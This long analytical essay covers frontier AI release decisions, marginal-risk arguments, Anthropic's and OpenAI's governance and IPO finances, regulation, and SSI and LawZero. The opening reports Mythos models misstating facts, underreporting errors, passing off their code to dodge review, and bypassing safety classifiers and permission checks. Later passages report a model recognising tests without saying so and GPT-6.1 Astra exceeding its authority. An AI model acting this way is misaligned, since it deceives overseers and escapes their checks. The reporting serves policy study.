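Internal deployment can cause harm without any release, as it did in the July attack on Hugging Face. Everyday work produces smaller failures. Anthropic examined 886 cases in which its staff used a nearly final version of Mythos 5. In 41 of them, or about 5%, the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In one case, while monitoring a change to some classifiers, it checked for only one kind of error and reported that all was well. When staff realised something had gone wrong, it underestimated the number of errors by a factor of 20. Another time, it tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review.

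In September, Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring had detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and starting other agents with their permission checks turned off, apparently to finish its task. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean up to 1,000 cases in 10 million outputs. Anthropic found no sign of long-term deception, but it did find the model unusually good at completing side tasks without being noticed.

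### When a rival has already released something similar

When deciding on a release, a company may consider the model's marginal risk, which is how much it adds to the danger from models that people can already use. Measuring a model against a baseline is often sensible, because the total risk from AI is much harder to estimate. But using a competitor's model as the baseline is disputed.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found this idea in at least six of 13 published safety frameworks. The six companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Two of them set out their reasoning and conditions, as the frameworks stood in October 2025:

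- Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this posed a serious risk to the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's original policy of 2023 had allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.
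- OpenAI might do so if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a highly dangerous capability without comparable safeguards. It would have to judge that the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly, remain more protective than the rival, and share information to prove it.

The other four companies were less specific. Google DeepMind said it might adjust its security for a model if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities. Under Meta's framework, a model counted as critical only if a catastrophe couldn't happen without it. Microsoft compared its models with available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon asked whether a model helped people more than existing tools did. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 2025 clause is evidence of how the company reasoned then.

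These clauses address the reasonable concern that, if criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model gives up revenue and deprives honest users of it while preventing little harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would contribute to $10 million of damage a year. If 90% of that damage would happen anyway because attackers would switch to an equivalent model, withholding the original prevents only $1 million. If only 40% would happen anyway, it prevents $6 million.

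The argument therefore depends on attackers knowing about the other model and being able to switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubted both assumptions. An attacker may know only the most famous model, or may not have the skill to run an open-weight model. Two models with different strengths may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. And a company has to judge its rival's capabilities and safeguards from the outside, when it often struggles to judge its own.

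The argument also works less well for other kinds of harm. Accidents increase as more people use unsafe models. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, so the second model adds risk even if the first was already dangerous. Williams and colleagues remarked that it was hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

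### How small increases add up

Even if every company measures marginal risk correctly, the total can grow a great deal. Suppose that each release raises the total risk by 5%, and that each developer considers this acceptable. After *n* releases, the total is

(1 + 0.05)^*n*

times what it was at the start. After ten releases it is about 1.63 times as high, a rise of 63%. If five companies made two releases each, each company could truthfully say that it had raised the risk by only about 10%.

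This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the companies instead measured every release against the risk before the first one and agreed to cap the total rise at 20%. Three releases would raise the risk by about 16%. A fourth would bring the total rise to almost 22%, so someone would have to strengthen a safeguard or withdraw an older model before that release.

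Williams and colleagues compared the gradual rise to water heating up around a frog that doesn't notice. They also described a faster version, in which one careless developer leads the others to lower their safeguards all at once. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would keep it from having the weakest safeguards, but the company that did have the weakest would still determine how far the others could lower theirs.

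The example leaves out benefits. A release that helps defenders can lower the total risk, and a 63% rise in a very small risk may still be small. But no company or government keeps a reliable total. In June Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "very low", though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. In September it raised the rating to "low" because of the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, and released Fable 5.1 the same day. Since these ratings aren't probabilities, outsiders can't tell how large the increase was or how many more such increases would be acceptable.

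### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had to switch off both models for everyone to be sure of complying (quoted in Willison, 2026). The order was an unusual use of export controls. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers to consider whether they needed ways to check their users' nationality.

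According to Fortune (2026), the government feared that people could get around the safeguards. Anthropic had concluded that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". The order gave no details of the security concern, so outsiders couldn't tell from it who was right.

On 26 June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. The less restricted version therefore returned first, which makes sense if the government trusted vetting more than classifiers. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, Axios reported in *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the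 model’s return*. MeriTalk reported that these involved stronger safeguards against cyber misuse and closer cooperation with the government.

OpenAI faced similar pressure. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, it first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July. The British AI Security Institute had found jailbreaks that worked across cyber tasks "within hours", which OpenAI said it fixed before the release. Governments can therefore delay a release after a company has decided the model is safe enough, and they can do so without explaining why, which makes it hard to learn from the disagreement.

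### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's framework. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that wasn't being done under stricter controls. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, but withheld the advanced cyber functions from the public.

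Customers could use Astra before they could read some of the independent evidence about it. The AI Security Institute tested the model before its release but published its findings on supply-chain attacks on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. The tests ran without OpenAI's cyber filters, so they don't show how often the public version would carry out such attacks, but the findings would still have helped a company decide whether to give Astra access to its code.

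OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October but shelved it after internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). In those tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

The two decisions dealt with different problems. OpenAI was worried about a capability of GPT-6 Astra and could withhold the related functions from most users. But an agent that exceeds its authority might do so in any kind of task, so blocking one subject would not be enough. The developer has to change the model, restrict everything it can access or keep it from the public. Shelving a public release doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model internally.

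### What the two companies did differently

OpenAI and Anthropic both compare models with capability thresholds, restrict the riskiest functions and give vetted users wider access. Both have also released models that had crossed a threshold. A high capability rating changed the safeguards and the order in which people got access, but it did not lead to a permanent ban on release at either company.

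Anthropic and OpenAI were cautious about different things. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber capabilities, although its Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this. OpenAI began selling GPT-6 Astra within days of giving it the highest cyber rating, but later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while acknowledging that the risk from misalignment had risen. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved much worse than Fable 5.1, and the public doesn't have results from the same tests on both, so these decisions don't show that OpenAI is the more careful company.

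The first Claude is probably the clearest example of a safety-oriented company withholding a model that a rival would have sold. Anthropic held it back in 2022 and didn't release it until 2023, after OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and shown that a company in the same position would sell such a model. Mythos Preview is a less certain case. OpenAI soon had a similar model, but that doesn't prove it would have sold Mythos Preview without restrictions.

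GPT-6.1 Astra would be the strongest example if OpenAI still counts as safety-oriented, because the company gave up a planned launch. Some competitors appear to have lower standards. The Center for AI Safety reports a campaign group's claim that SpaceXAI may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency reports. But we don't know whether SpaceXAI or anyone else would have sold a model with GPT-6.1 Astra's test results.

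In the two Anthropic cases, the company delayed the release and later sold the same model or a more capable one. Such delays can give defenders time, but they are weaker evidence of restraint than permanently giving up a profitable model. A company may also abandon models without telling anyone. An unreleased model doesn't prove restraint, because it may be unfinished or too expensive to run.

### Where the procedure fails

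A good release decision depends on good tests, and outside testers often have little time to run them. Some told Axios that they now get days with a new model instead of weeks. They may also have to share a single connection with a limit on requests, which prevents them from running large tests before the launch. Good tests are also expensive. One firm that wanted to build a harder cybersecurity test would have had to compete with foreign governments to buy details of unpublished flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

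A model's behaviour during testing can also distort the results. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often recognised tests or thought about how an automated grader would score it, and didn't always mention this in its written reasoning. Even the helpful-only version considered refusing or held back on a small share of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this changed its conclusions, but a model that holds back will seem less capable than it is, and the judgement on CB-2 was already close.

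Tests become less useful as models improve. By June, Claude models had beaten the best human results on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so the company stopped relying on them to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. In September it said it would retire a test of whether models could evade the screening of DNA orders, because a good score didn't show that the design would work. Both decisions are defensible, but they leave more to the judgement of the company's staff, which is harder for outsiders to check than a test score.

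The thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's policy went from version 2.2 in May 2025 to version 3.3 by June 2026. One of the older thresholds for AI research became a broader one about misaligned systems in important roles, which the company thinks several of its past models would meet. That revision brought more models under scrutiny, so changes don't always loosen a policy. Still, a developer that can rewrite a threshold as its models approach it can avoid ever having to stop. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the results. They found that safety practices emerging at AI companies often don't fit such frameworks.

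The company that decides whether a model is safe enough also earns money from releasing it. Even honest staff may give the benefit of the doubt to a model they have spent months building. Outside testers also have a reason to avoid displeasing the company. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

According to the Center for AI Safety, Illinois has become the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers. But Anthropic published the three system cards discussed here within 12 weeks, so a developer could release several models before an annual auditor examined them. To influence a release decision, auditors would need access during training and enough time to finish before the launch date, and someone other than the developer would need the power to postpone the launch.

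## What holds a company to its purpose under commercial pressure

A company that makes its own release decisions will stay careful only while its leaders want to and can afford to. Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence so far of what such a company can afford, because a company must publish its accounts before selling shares to the public.

### From training costs to releases

Frontier models cost more to train than a young company earns, so the company needs investors. Investors want revenue to grow, and customers pay for models that are at least as good as a rival's. The company therefore has to keep releasing better models, which cost even more to train. Its staff hold shares, so they also gain from a successful launch and may lose from a delay.

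Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge* (2026) gives these figures from the prospectus, in millions of dollars:

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 | 1,531 |
| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 | 8,309 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 | 41,965 |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 693 | 80,748 |

American rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but half-year figures are usually unaudited. The operating loss is a better guide to commercial pressure than the net loss, because most of the net loss since 2024 comes from notes that investors can exchange for shares. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that these notes become more valuable when Anthropic's valuation rises, and that accounting rules record the increase as a loss.

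From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's operating costs exceeded its revenue by $11.6 billion, and it needed outside money to cover the gap. By the second quarter of 2026 it was making an operating profit, but it had also signed contracts it can't cancel for chips and data centres, worth roughly $500 billion by the Los Angeles Times' count. These include $120.5 billion to a SpaceX subsidiary, $114.5 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. A later summary, HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17*, puts all future commitments at about $900 billion, with about $70 billion due in the next 12 months.

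Anthropic would owe this money even if it stopped training models, but many of its customers could leave at any time. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Amazon and Google, which sell Anthropic computing power, also invest in it, resell Claude and compete with it.

Anthropic could still afford a pause of several months. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Together these would cover three years of commitments at $70 billion a year, before counting revenue or other costs. A pause would harm the company's growth more than its finances, and investors have paid for that growth. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from June 2026, the research firm PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation at the time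 made sense only if revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030.

Staff also have a lot of money at stake. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites an estimate that about 2,800 employees hold at least $1 million in vested shares, in a company with just over 5,000 staff. Wealth can make people more independent, since someone with a million dollars can afford to resign over a bad decision. But employees with unvested shares lose money by leaving, and those who stay have a financial reason to want the next launch to go ahead.

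### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Delaware created in 2013. Directors of an ordinary company must act in its best interests, which usually means the shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance those interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long term benefit of humanity".

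Public benefit corporation status gives a careful board some protection. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk. Musk's offer was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other considerations. In 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that such companies don't have to get the highest reasonable price when they are up for sale, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026).

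The form gives much weaker protection against a careless board. The company must report on its mission at least every two years, but nobody has to audit the report. Only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting the public benefit, and they must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. At Anthropic's closing price on its first day of trading, $2 million would have bought about 20,600 shares, so a few wealthy employees could bring a case. People who own no shares could not bring such a case even if one of Anthropic's models had harmed them.

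A shareholder who sued would also have trouble winning. Anthropic told investors that the law protects directors who make informed, disinterested decisions after considering all three interests. A board that discussed a dangerous release and decided the benefits were worth the risk could have a good defence. Courts have heard very few cases of this kind, so nobody knows how bad a board's conduct would have to be for it to lose.

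NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that the board might not settle conflicts in shareholders' favour, and that the company may delay or give up business for the sake of its purpose. The prospectus doesn't rank the mission above profit, so the board may put safety first but doesn't have to. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation is stricter on paper, requiring its board to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on safety and security questions.

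### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic argued that its legal form allowed directors to consider the public's interests but didn't make them accountable to the public. To address this, it created a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share, Class T, which pays nothing and can't be sold. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the arrangement as Anthropic's lawyers, described it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The Trust would at first choose one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Trustees serve one-year terms and appoint their successors after consulting the company. They get advance notice of some major decisions and can request information, though the company can withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential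 data.

The company chose the first five trustees, including Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation. By mid-2026, Kingston (2026), a professor of business ethics, could find only three trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought the Trust now had more expertise in foreign policy and economics than in keeping AI under control, though Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone. The prospectus describes a trust with five members, so others may have joined since.

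In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, had joined its board and that the Trust's appointees were now a majority. Jay Kreps, a Trust appointee, left the board in May. By Kingston's count, this left three directors appointed by the Trust and three elected by stockholders.

Under the prospectus, the Trust elects three of the board's seven directors, and the other stockholders elect three. The founders have 50.1% of the stockholders' votes through a single Class F share, so they can choose the three stockholder directors. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

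Suppose the Trust's three directors want to stop a training run, the three stockholder directors want to continue, and the seventh seat is empty. A tied vote defeats the motion to stop, and training continues. If large training runs needed the board's approval in advance, the same tie would prevent the run. The Trust's power depends partly on who sits in the seventh seat and on which decisions need the board's approval.

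The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself, as an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023. A board majority normally could, but Gadinis points out that the Trust may not be able to replace a majority of directors. The Trust has appointed directors, but it isn't publicly known to have removed one or stopped a project. This doesn't prove that it is powerless, because Anthropic said in 2023 that it didn't expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions.

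### Who can overrule the Trust

Stockholders can also change the Trust without its consent if a large enough majority agrees. Morley and his co-authors called this a failsafe against the trustees and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the prospectus, argued that this could leave the Trust without real power, even if its designers meant well.

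The founders' share changes who could use the failsafe. Suppose an amendment needs 75% of the votes (an invented figure) and the founders' 50.1% counts towards it. Outside investors could not reach 75% without the founders. With the founders' support, an amendment would need another 24.9 points out of the remaining 49.9, or about half of the other votes.

Anthropic's structure protects it well against shareholders who want faster growth, because public investors can't take control, however much stock they buy. The founders keep their majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. But the founders also run the company, and the Trust has much less power over them than over outside investors. The arrangement works if the founders are careful and the danger comes from investors, but it would do much less if the founders lost interest in safety. When Anthropic's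 founders left OpenAI, they thought this had happened to its leaders.

### OpenAI's board and its staff

OpenAI is one case in which a board used its formal power. In 2019 the organisation, then a nonprofit, created a subsidiary that could take investors' money and pay them a limited return. The nonprofit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with the directors.

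More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

This was an imperfect test of whether a board can enforce safety, because the board wasn't trying to stop a particular dangerous model and explained itself badly. But the episode showed that a board can have the legal right to act and still lose if the staff can take their skills elsewhere. Employees used that power in 2023 to restore the chief executive, but they could also use it in favour of safety by threatening to leave over a reckless release.

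OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities. This is one of the few cases in which outside officials made a safety-oriented company keep a restraint it had planned to remove.

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2026) reports that the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints all of the corporation's directors, and that the Foundation's safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. However, nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, so the directors mostly oversee themselves. Fried, whose paper on such arrangements Fortune discusses, argues that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. He also thinks that the attempt to protect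 safety by dismissing Altman made it worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, but the public accounts don't show whether the committee's veto contributed to that decision.

OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it was even weaker. The charter suggested that a typical trigger would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success, and no outsider could have forced it to act. It never announced that the condition had been met, and it has since dropped the promise.

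### One promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause had a similar weakness. In September 2023, when it was worth about $4 billion, the company published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which it said "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safeguards. But it reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

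According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, one critic says employees told him more than a dozen times that Anthropic's policy "binds them to a mast". This refers to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who couldn't untie himself, Anthropic could rewrite its policy.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, replaced some numerical limits with thresholds that required more judgement. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 because the commitments had become harder for outsiders to check. It lowered the score again to 1.7 in October 2025.

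Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Anthropic replaced it with a roadmap of safety goals that it called ambitious but non-binding, regular risk reports, and outside review in certain cases. It also turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

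Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would leave the frontier to the developers with the weakest protections. The Centre for the Governance of AI largely agreed. It noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any existing protections, and thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But it warned that other companies which had copied the original policy might now drop their commitments too.

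The essay argues, less charitably, that each weakening came at a higher valuation and that investors had made a pause too expensive to promise. The timing fits, since Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it dropped the pledge. However, its valuation rose almost continuously over these years, so any policy change would have come at a higher valuation than the last. Competition and investors' expectations are also hard to separate as causes, since investors worry about a pause largely because rivals would use it to catch up.

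A promise that a company can withdraw still has some force if withdrawing it would harm the company. In this case the harm seems to have been small. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in May, although SaferAI's low grade was public throughout. By contrast, Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude cost it a $200 million contract, and it told a court that billions in revenue were at risk, so it was evidently willing to lose money over a principle. According to the essay, customers noticed and rewarded this refusal, but they can't easily see restraint in training.

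Later revisions restored some oversight but not the pledge. Version 3.2 lets the Trust demand outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. This gives the trustees better information about the models, but no authority to stop Anthropic from training the next one.

### The listing and Amodei's pledge

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

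That value includes shares that employees could receive later. Counting only existing shares, it was about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Nine days later, Nolan (2026) wrote in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company's value had slipped closer to $1 trillion, but some of that apparent fall may come from counting shares differently.

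Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned buyers of existential risk and also said that safety work was expensive, had unclear returns and competed with computing power and staff for limited funds. The prospectus didn't say how much Anthropic spends on safety, though the company had separately said that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in a sample week in July. Without regular figures, neither investors nor the public can see whether commercial pressure is reducing that share.

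On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems, taking as long as is necessary" to be confident they were safe and would remain under human control. The Los Angeles Times reports that he compared the company to a driver who could go 200 miles an hour but chooses 90.

Shareholders can do little to make him break this promise. They can't outvote the founders, and the law lets the board accept lower profits for the sake of the company's mission. But they can sell their shares, which makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and pay staff in stock. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested before the listing that some investors might value the company less because of its public benefit duty.

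Shareholders can do equally little to make Amodei keep his pledge. He didn't say what level of confidence would be enough or who would judge it, so a court would struggle to find that he had released a model too soon. An investor might sue if he had knowingly misled the market, but the case would be about the investor's losses, not the danger to the public. Anthropic's leaders interpret the pledge and can replace it, as with the first Responsible Scaling Policy. The pledge is also vaguer than that policy, which at least tied safeguards to particular capabilities.

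A listed company has to disclose more, and Gadinis thinks this could matter as much as the company's formal structure. A similar kind of disclosure led Anthropic to change a safeguard in June 2026. Fable 5's safeguard against people building rival frontier models at first made the model's answers worse without any notice to the user. Researchers found this in the system card within hours, and critics objected. About a day later, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Anyone can use this kind of pressure, but only against practices that the company discloses.

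### Rules the company can't rewrite

Governments have also introduced restraints, most of them recently. The most relevant ones differ a good deal in what they let an outsider do.

| Restraint | What it asks of a company | What happens if the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Public criticism, because the accord is voluntary |
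| Illinois's audit law | An independent audit every year | Enforcement by the state, though an audit may come after the release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and prompt reports of serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |
| The EU's AI Act | Risk assessment, protection and incident reports for the most capable general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, and possible withdrawal of the model from the EU market |

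Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the accord. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still make outside audits normal, and a company that refused one would have to explain why.

If Anthropic's founders decided in 2027 that caution was costing them too much, they could change the Responsible Scaling Policy and ignore the accord. The Trust's directors could object, but couldn't be sure of a majority. Shareholders could sue over the public benefit, but many would expect to profit from the change.

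An Illinois auditor would be harder to ignore. But if the audit measured the company against its own safety framework, the founders could weaken the framework first and then comply with it. New York's law has the same problem, because requiring a company to publish a policy doesn't ensure that the policy is strict. Its fines are also small for a company of this size. A $3 million fine equals about 23 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion for the quarter.

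The EU could do more to constrain a company. A fine of three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion. The European Commission can also require a company to reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw a model, regardless of the company's own policy. It has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how it will use them. A company could also avoid them by giving up European sales, which would be expensive but might seem worthwhile to leaders who believed they were close to superintelligence.

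The American government showed that it can stop a release when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The order would have worked just as well if the company's founders had changed their minds. But it applied to finished models, so Anthropic could continue to train new ones. It also depended on officials who wanted to intervene, and the Trump administration has since promised not to stifle AI. A restraint can last through a change of mind at the company only if someone outside has both the power to stop dangerous training and a reason to use it.

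## Companies that try to avoid the usual path to release

Anthropic and OpenAI have to weigh caution against lost sales each time they finish a model. Some organisations with similar fears about AI have tried to avoid that choice. Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) sells nothing, and the nonprofit LawZero wants to build AI without goals. The start-up Conjecture has investigated systems with limited abilities, while groups such as METR work only on other developers' models.

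### Building without selling

SSI's founders wanted to escape the cycle in which a company sells one model to pay for the next. They promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" and said their business model would be "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", as Hetzner (2024) reported in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*. A company without customers has no launch date to meet, and it doesn't show rivals what is possible until it releases something. Until then, the public also has no access to its models and can't misuse them.

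So far, investors have been willing to pay for this. SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). In July 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced that it had also invested, and that its new Vera Rubin systems would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold. The announcement did not include the size of the investment. Singh cites The Economist's figure of $5 billion, which would bring SSI's total to $8 billion. The Israeli newspaper Globes put the total at $7 billion.

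Even $8 billion is only about half of Anthropic's operating costs for the first six months of 2026. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever argued that such comparisons mislead, because rivals devote much of their computing power to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total at the time. Sutskever thought SSI had enough to prove its ideas, but the Nvidia deal suggests that it needed more to turn them into a powerful system.

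Having no customers doesn't remove commercial pressure, because investors still expect a return. If SSI keeps to its plan, investors can get one only when it releases a superintelligence, or when someone buys the company or their shares. The pressure would then be strongest when SSI makes its most important decision, whether to release a superintelligence. Asked how SSI would make money, Sutskever said the answer would "reveal itself". In 2025 he turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company, though his co-founder Daniel Gross left to join Meta. SSI's independence has therefore depended a good deal on Sutskever's personal willingness to refuse money.

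Sutskever has also become less sure of the plan. When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He gave two reasons for changing course: superintelligence might take a long time, and it is useful for people to see powerful AI, because even those who work on it find it hard to imagine systems that don't exist yet. He now placed more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". Even if SSI did go straight to superintelligence, he expected the company to release it gradually.

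Patel offered another argument for early release. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model fails badly once in 10 million conversations. If 50 employees each have 100 conversations a day with it, they will wait more than five years on average to see the failure. If a million customers each have ten conversations a day, it will happen about once a day. Automated tests could catch some of these failures before release, but only in situations their designers think to include.

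However, people can learn only from failures they can recover from. Gradual release therefore helps most if weaker models fail in the same ways as stronger ones but do less damage. If the worst failures appear only in the strongest models, customers of the weaker ones won't find them.

The system Sutskever has in mind would also be hard to test. He described something like "a superintelligent 15-year-old" that knows little at first but can learn any job after its release. Tests before release would examine it before it had learned to work as, say, a doctor or programmer. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, told Globes that constant learning could change a model's nature in unexpected ways.

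In August 2026, it looked as though SSI might release something. Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in the company, said on a podcast that its first model would come out that month. A partner at Andreessen Horowitz, another investor, then wrote that he had access to an unnamed model that would be the year's most important release, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). But as of mid-November, SSI had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch, which put the chance of any public release or announcement in 2026 at 8% and the chance that SSI would show the public nothing before the end of 2028 at 42%.

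The public still can't check whether SSI is keeping safety ahead of capabilities. Nvidia, which profits when AI companies buy more chips, said it had obtained "rare access" to the research before investing, but independent safety researchers can't read that work. Other developers can't use any safety methods SSI has discovered, so in the exposure calculation, SSI has not yet made protection arrive sooner.

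Secrecy may only postpone SSI's effect on the race. Sutskever expected that once a company released a new kind of AI, its competitors would know that "something different is possible" and would try to work out how it was done. Before a release, SSI still faces the risks of theft and internal deployment, and fewer outsiders could notice a problem.

### An AI that predicts but has no goals

LawZero, led by Yoshua Bengio, is trying to remove a different source of harm. Developers train chatbots to please people by rewarding them for the effects of their answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that this teaches models to flatter users and can give them goals that nobody intended. LawZero wants to build a system, Scientist AI, that understands the world but has no goal of changing it.

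Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out the design, which has four main parts:

1. A program sorts the training data into facts and communication acts. A thermometer reading is a fact. If a minister says that the economy will grow, the fact is only that the minister said so, and whether it will grow remains an open question.
2. Developers train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Given "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", it might answer 0.05.
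3. Training rewards the Predictor only for matching the evidence in a fixed dataset, never for what happens after someone reads its answer.
4. Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor whether doing so would cause harm.

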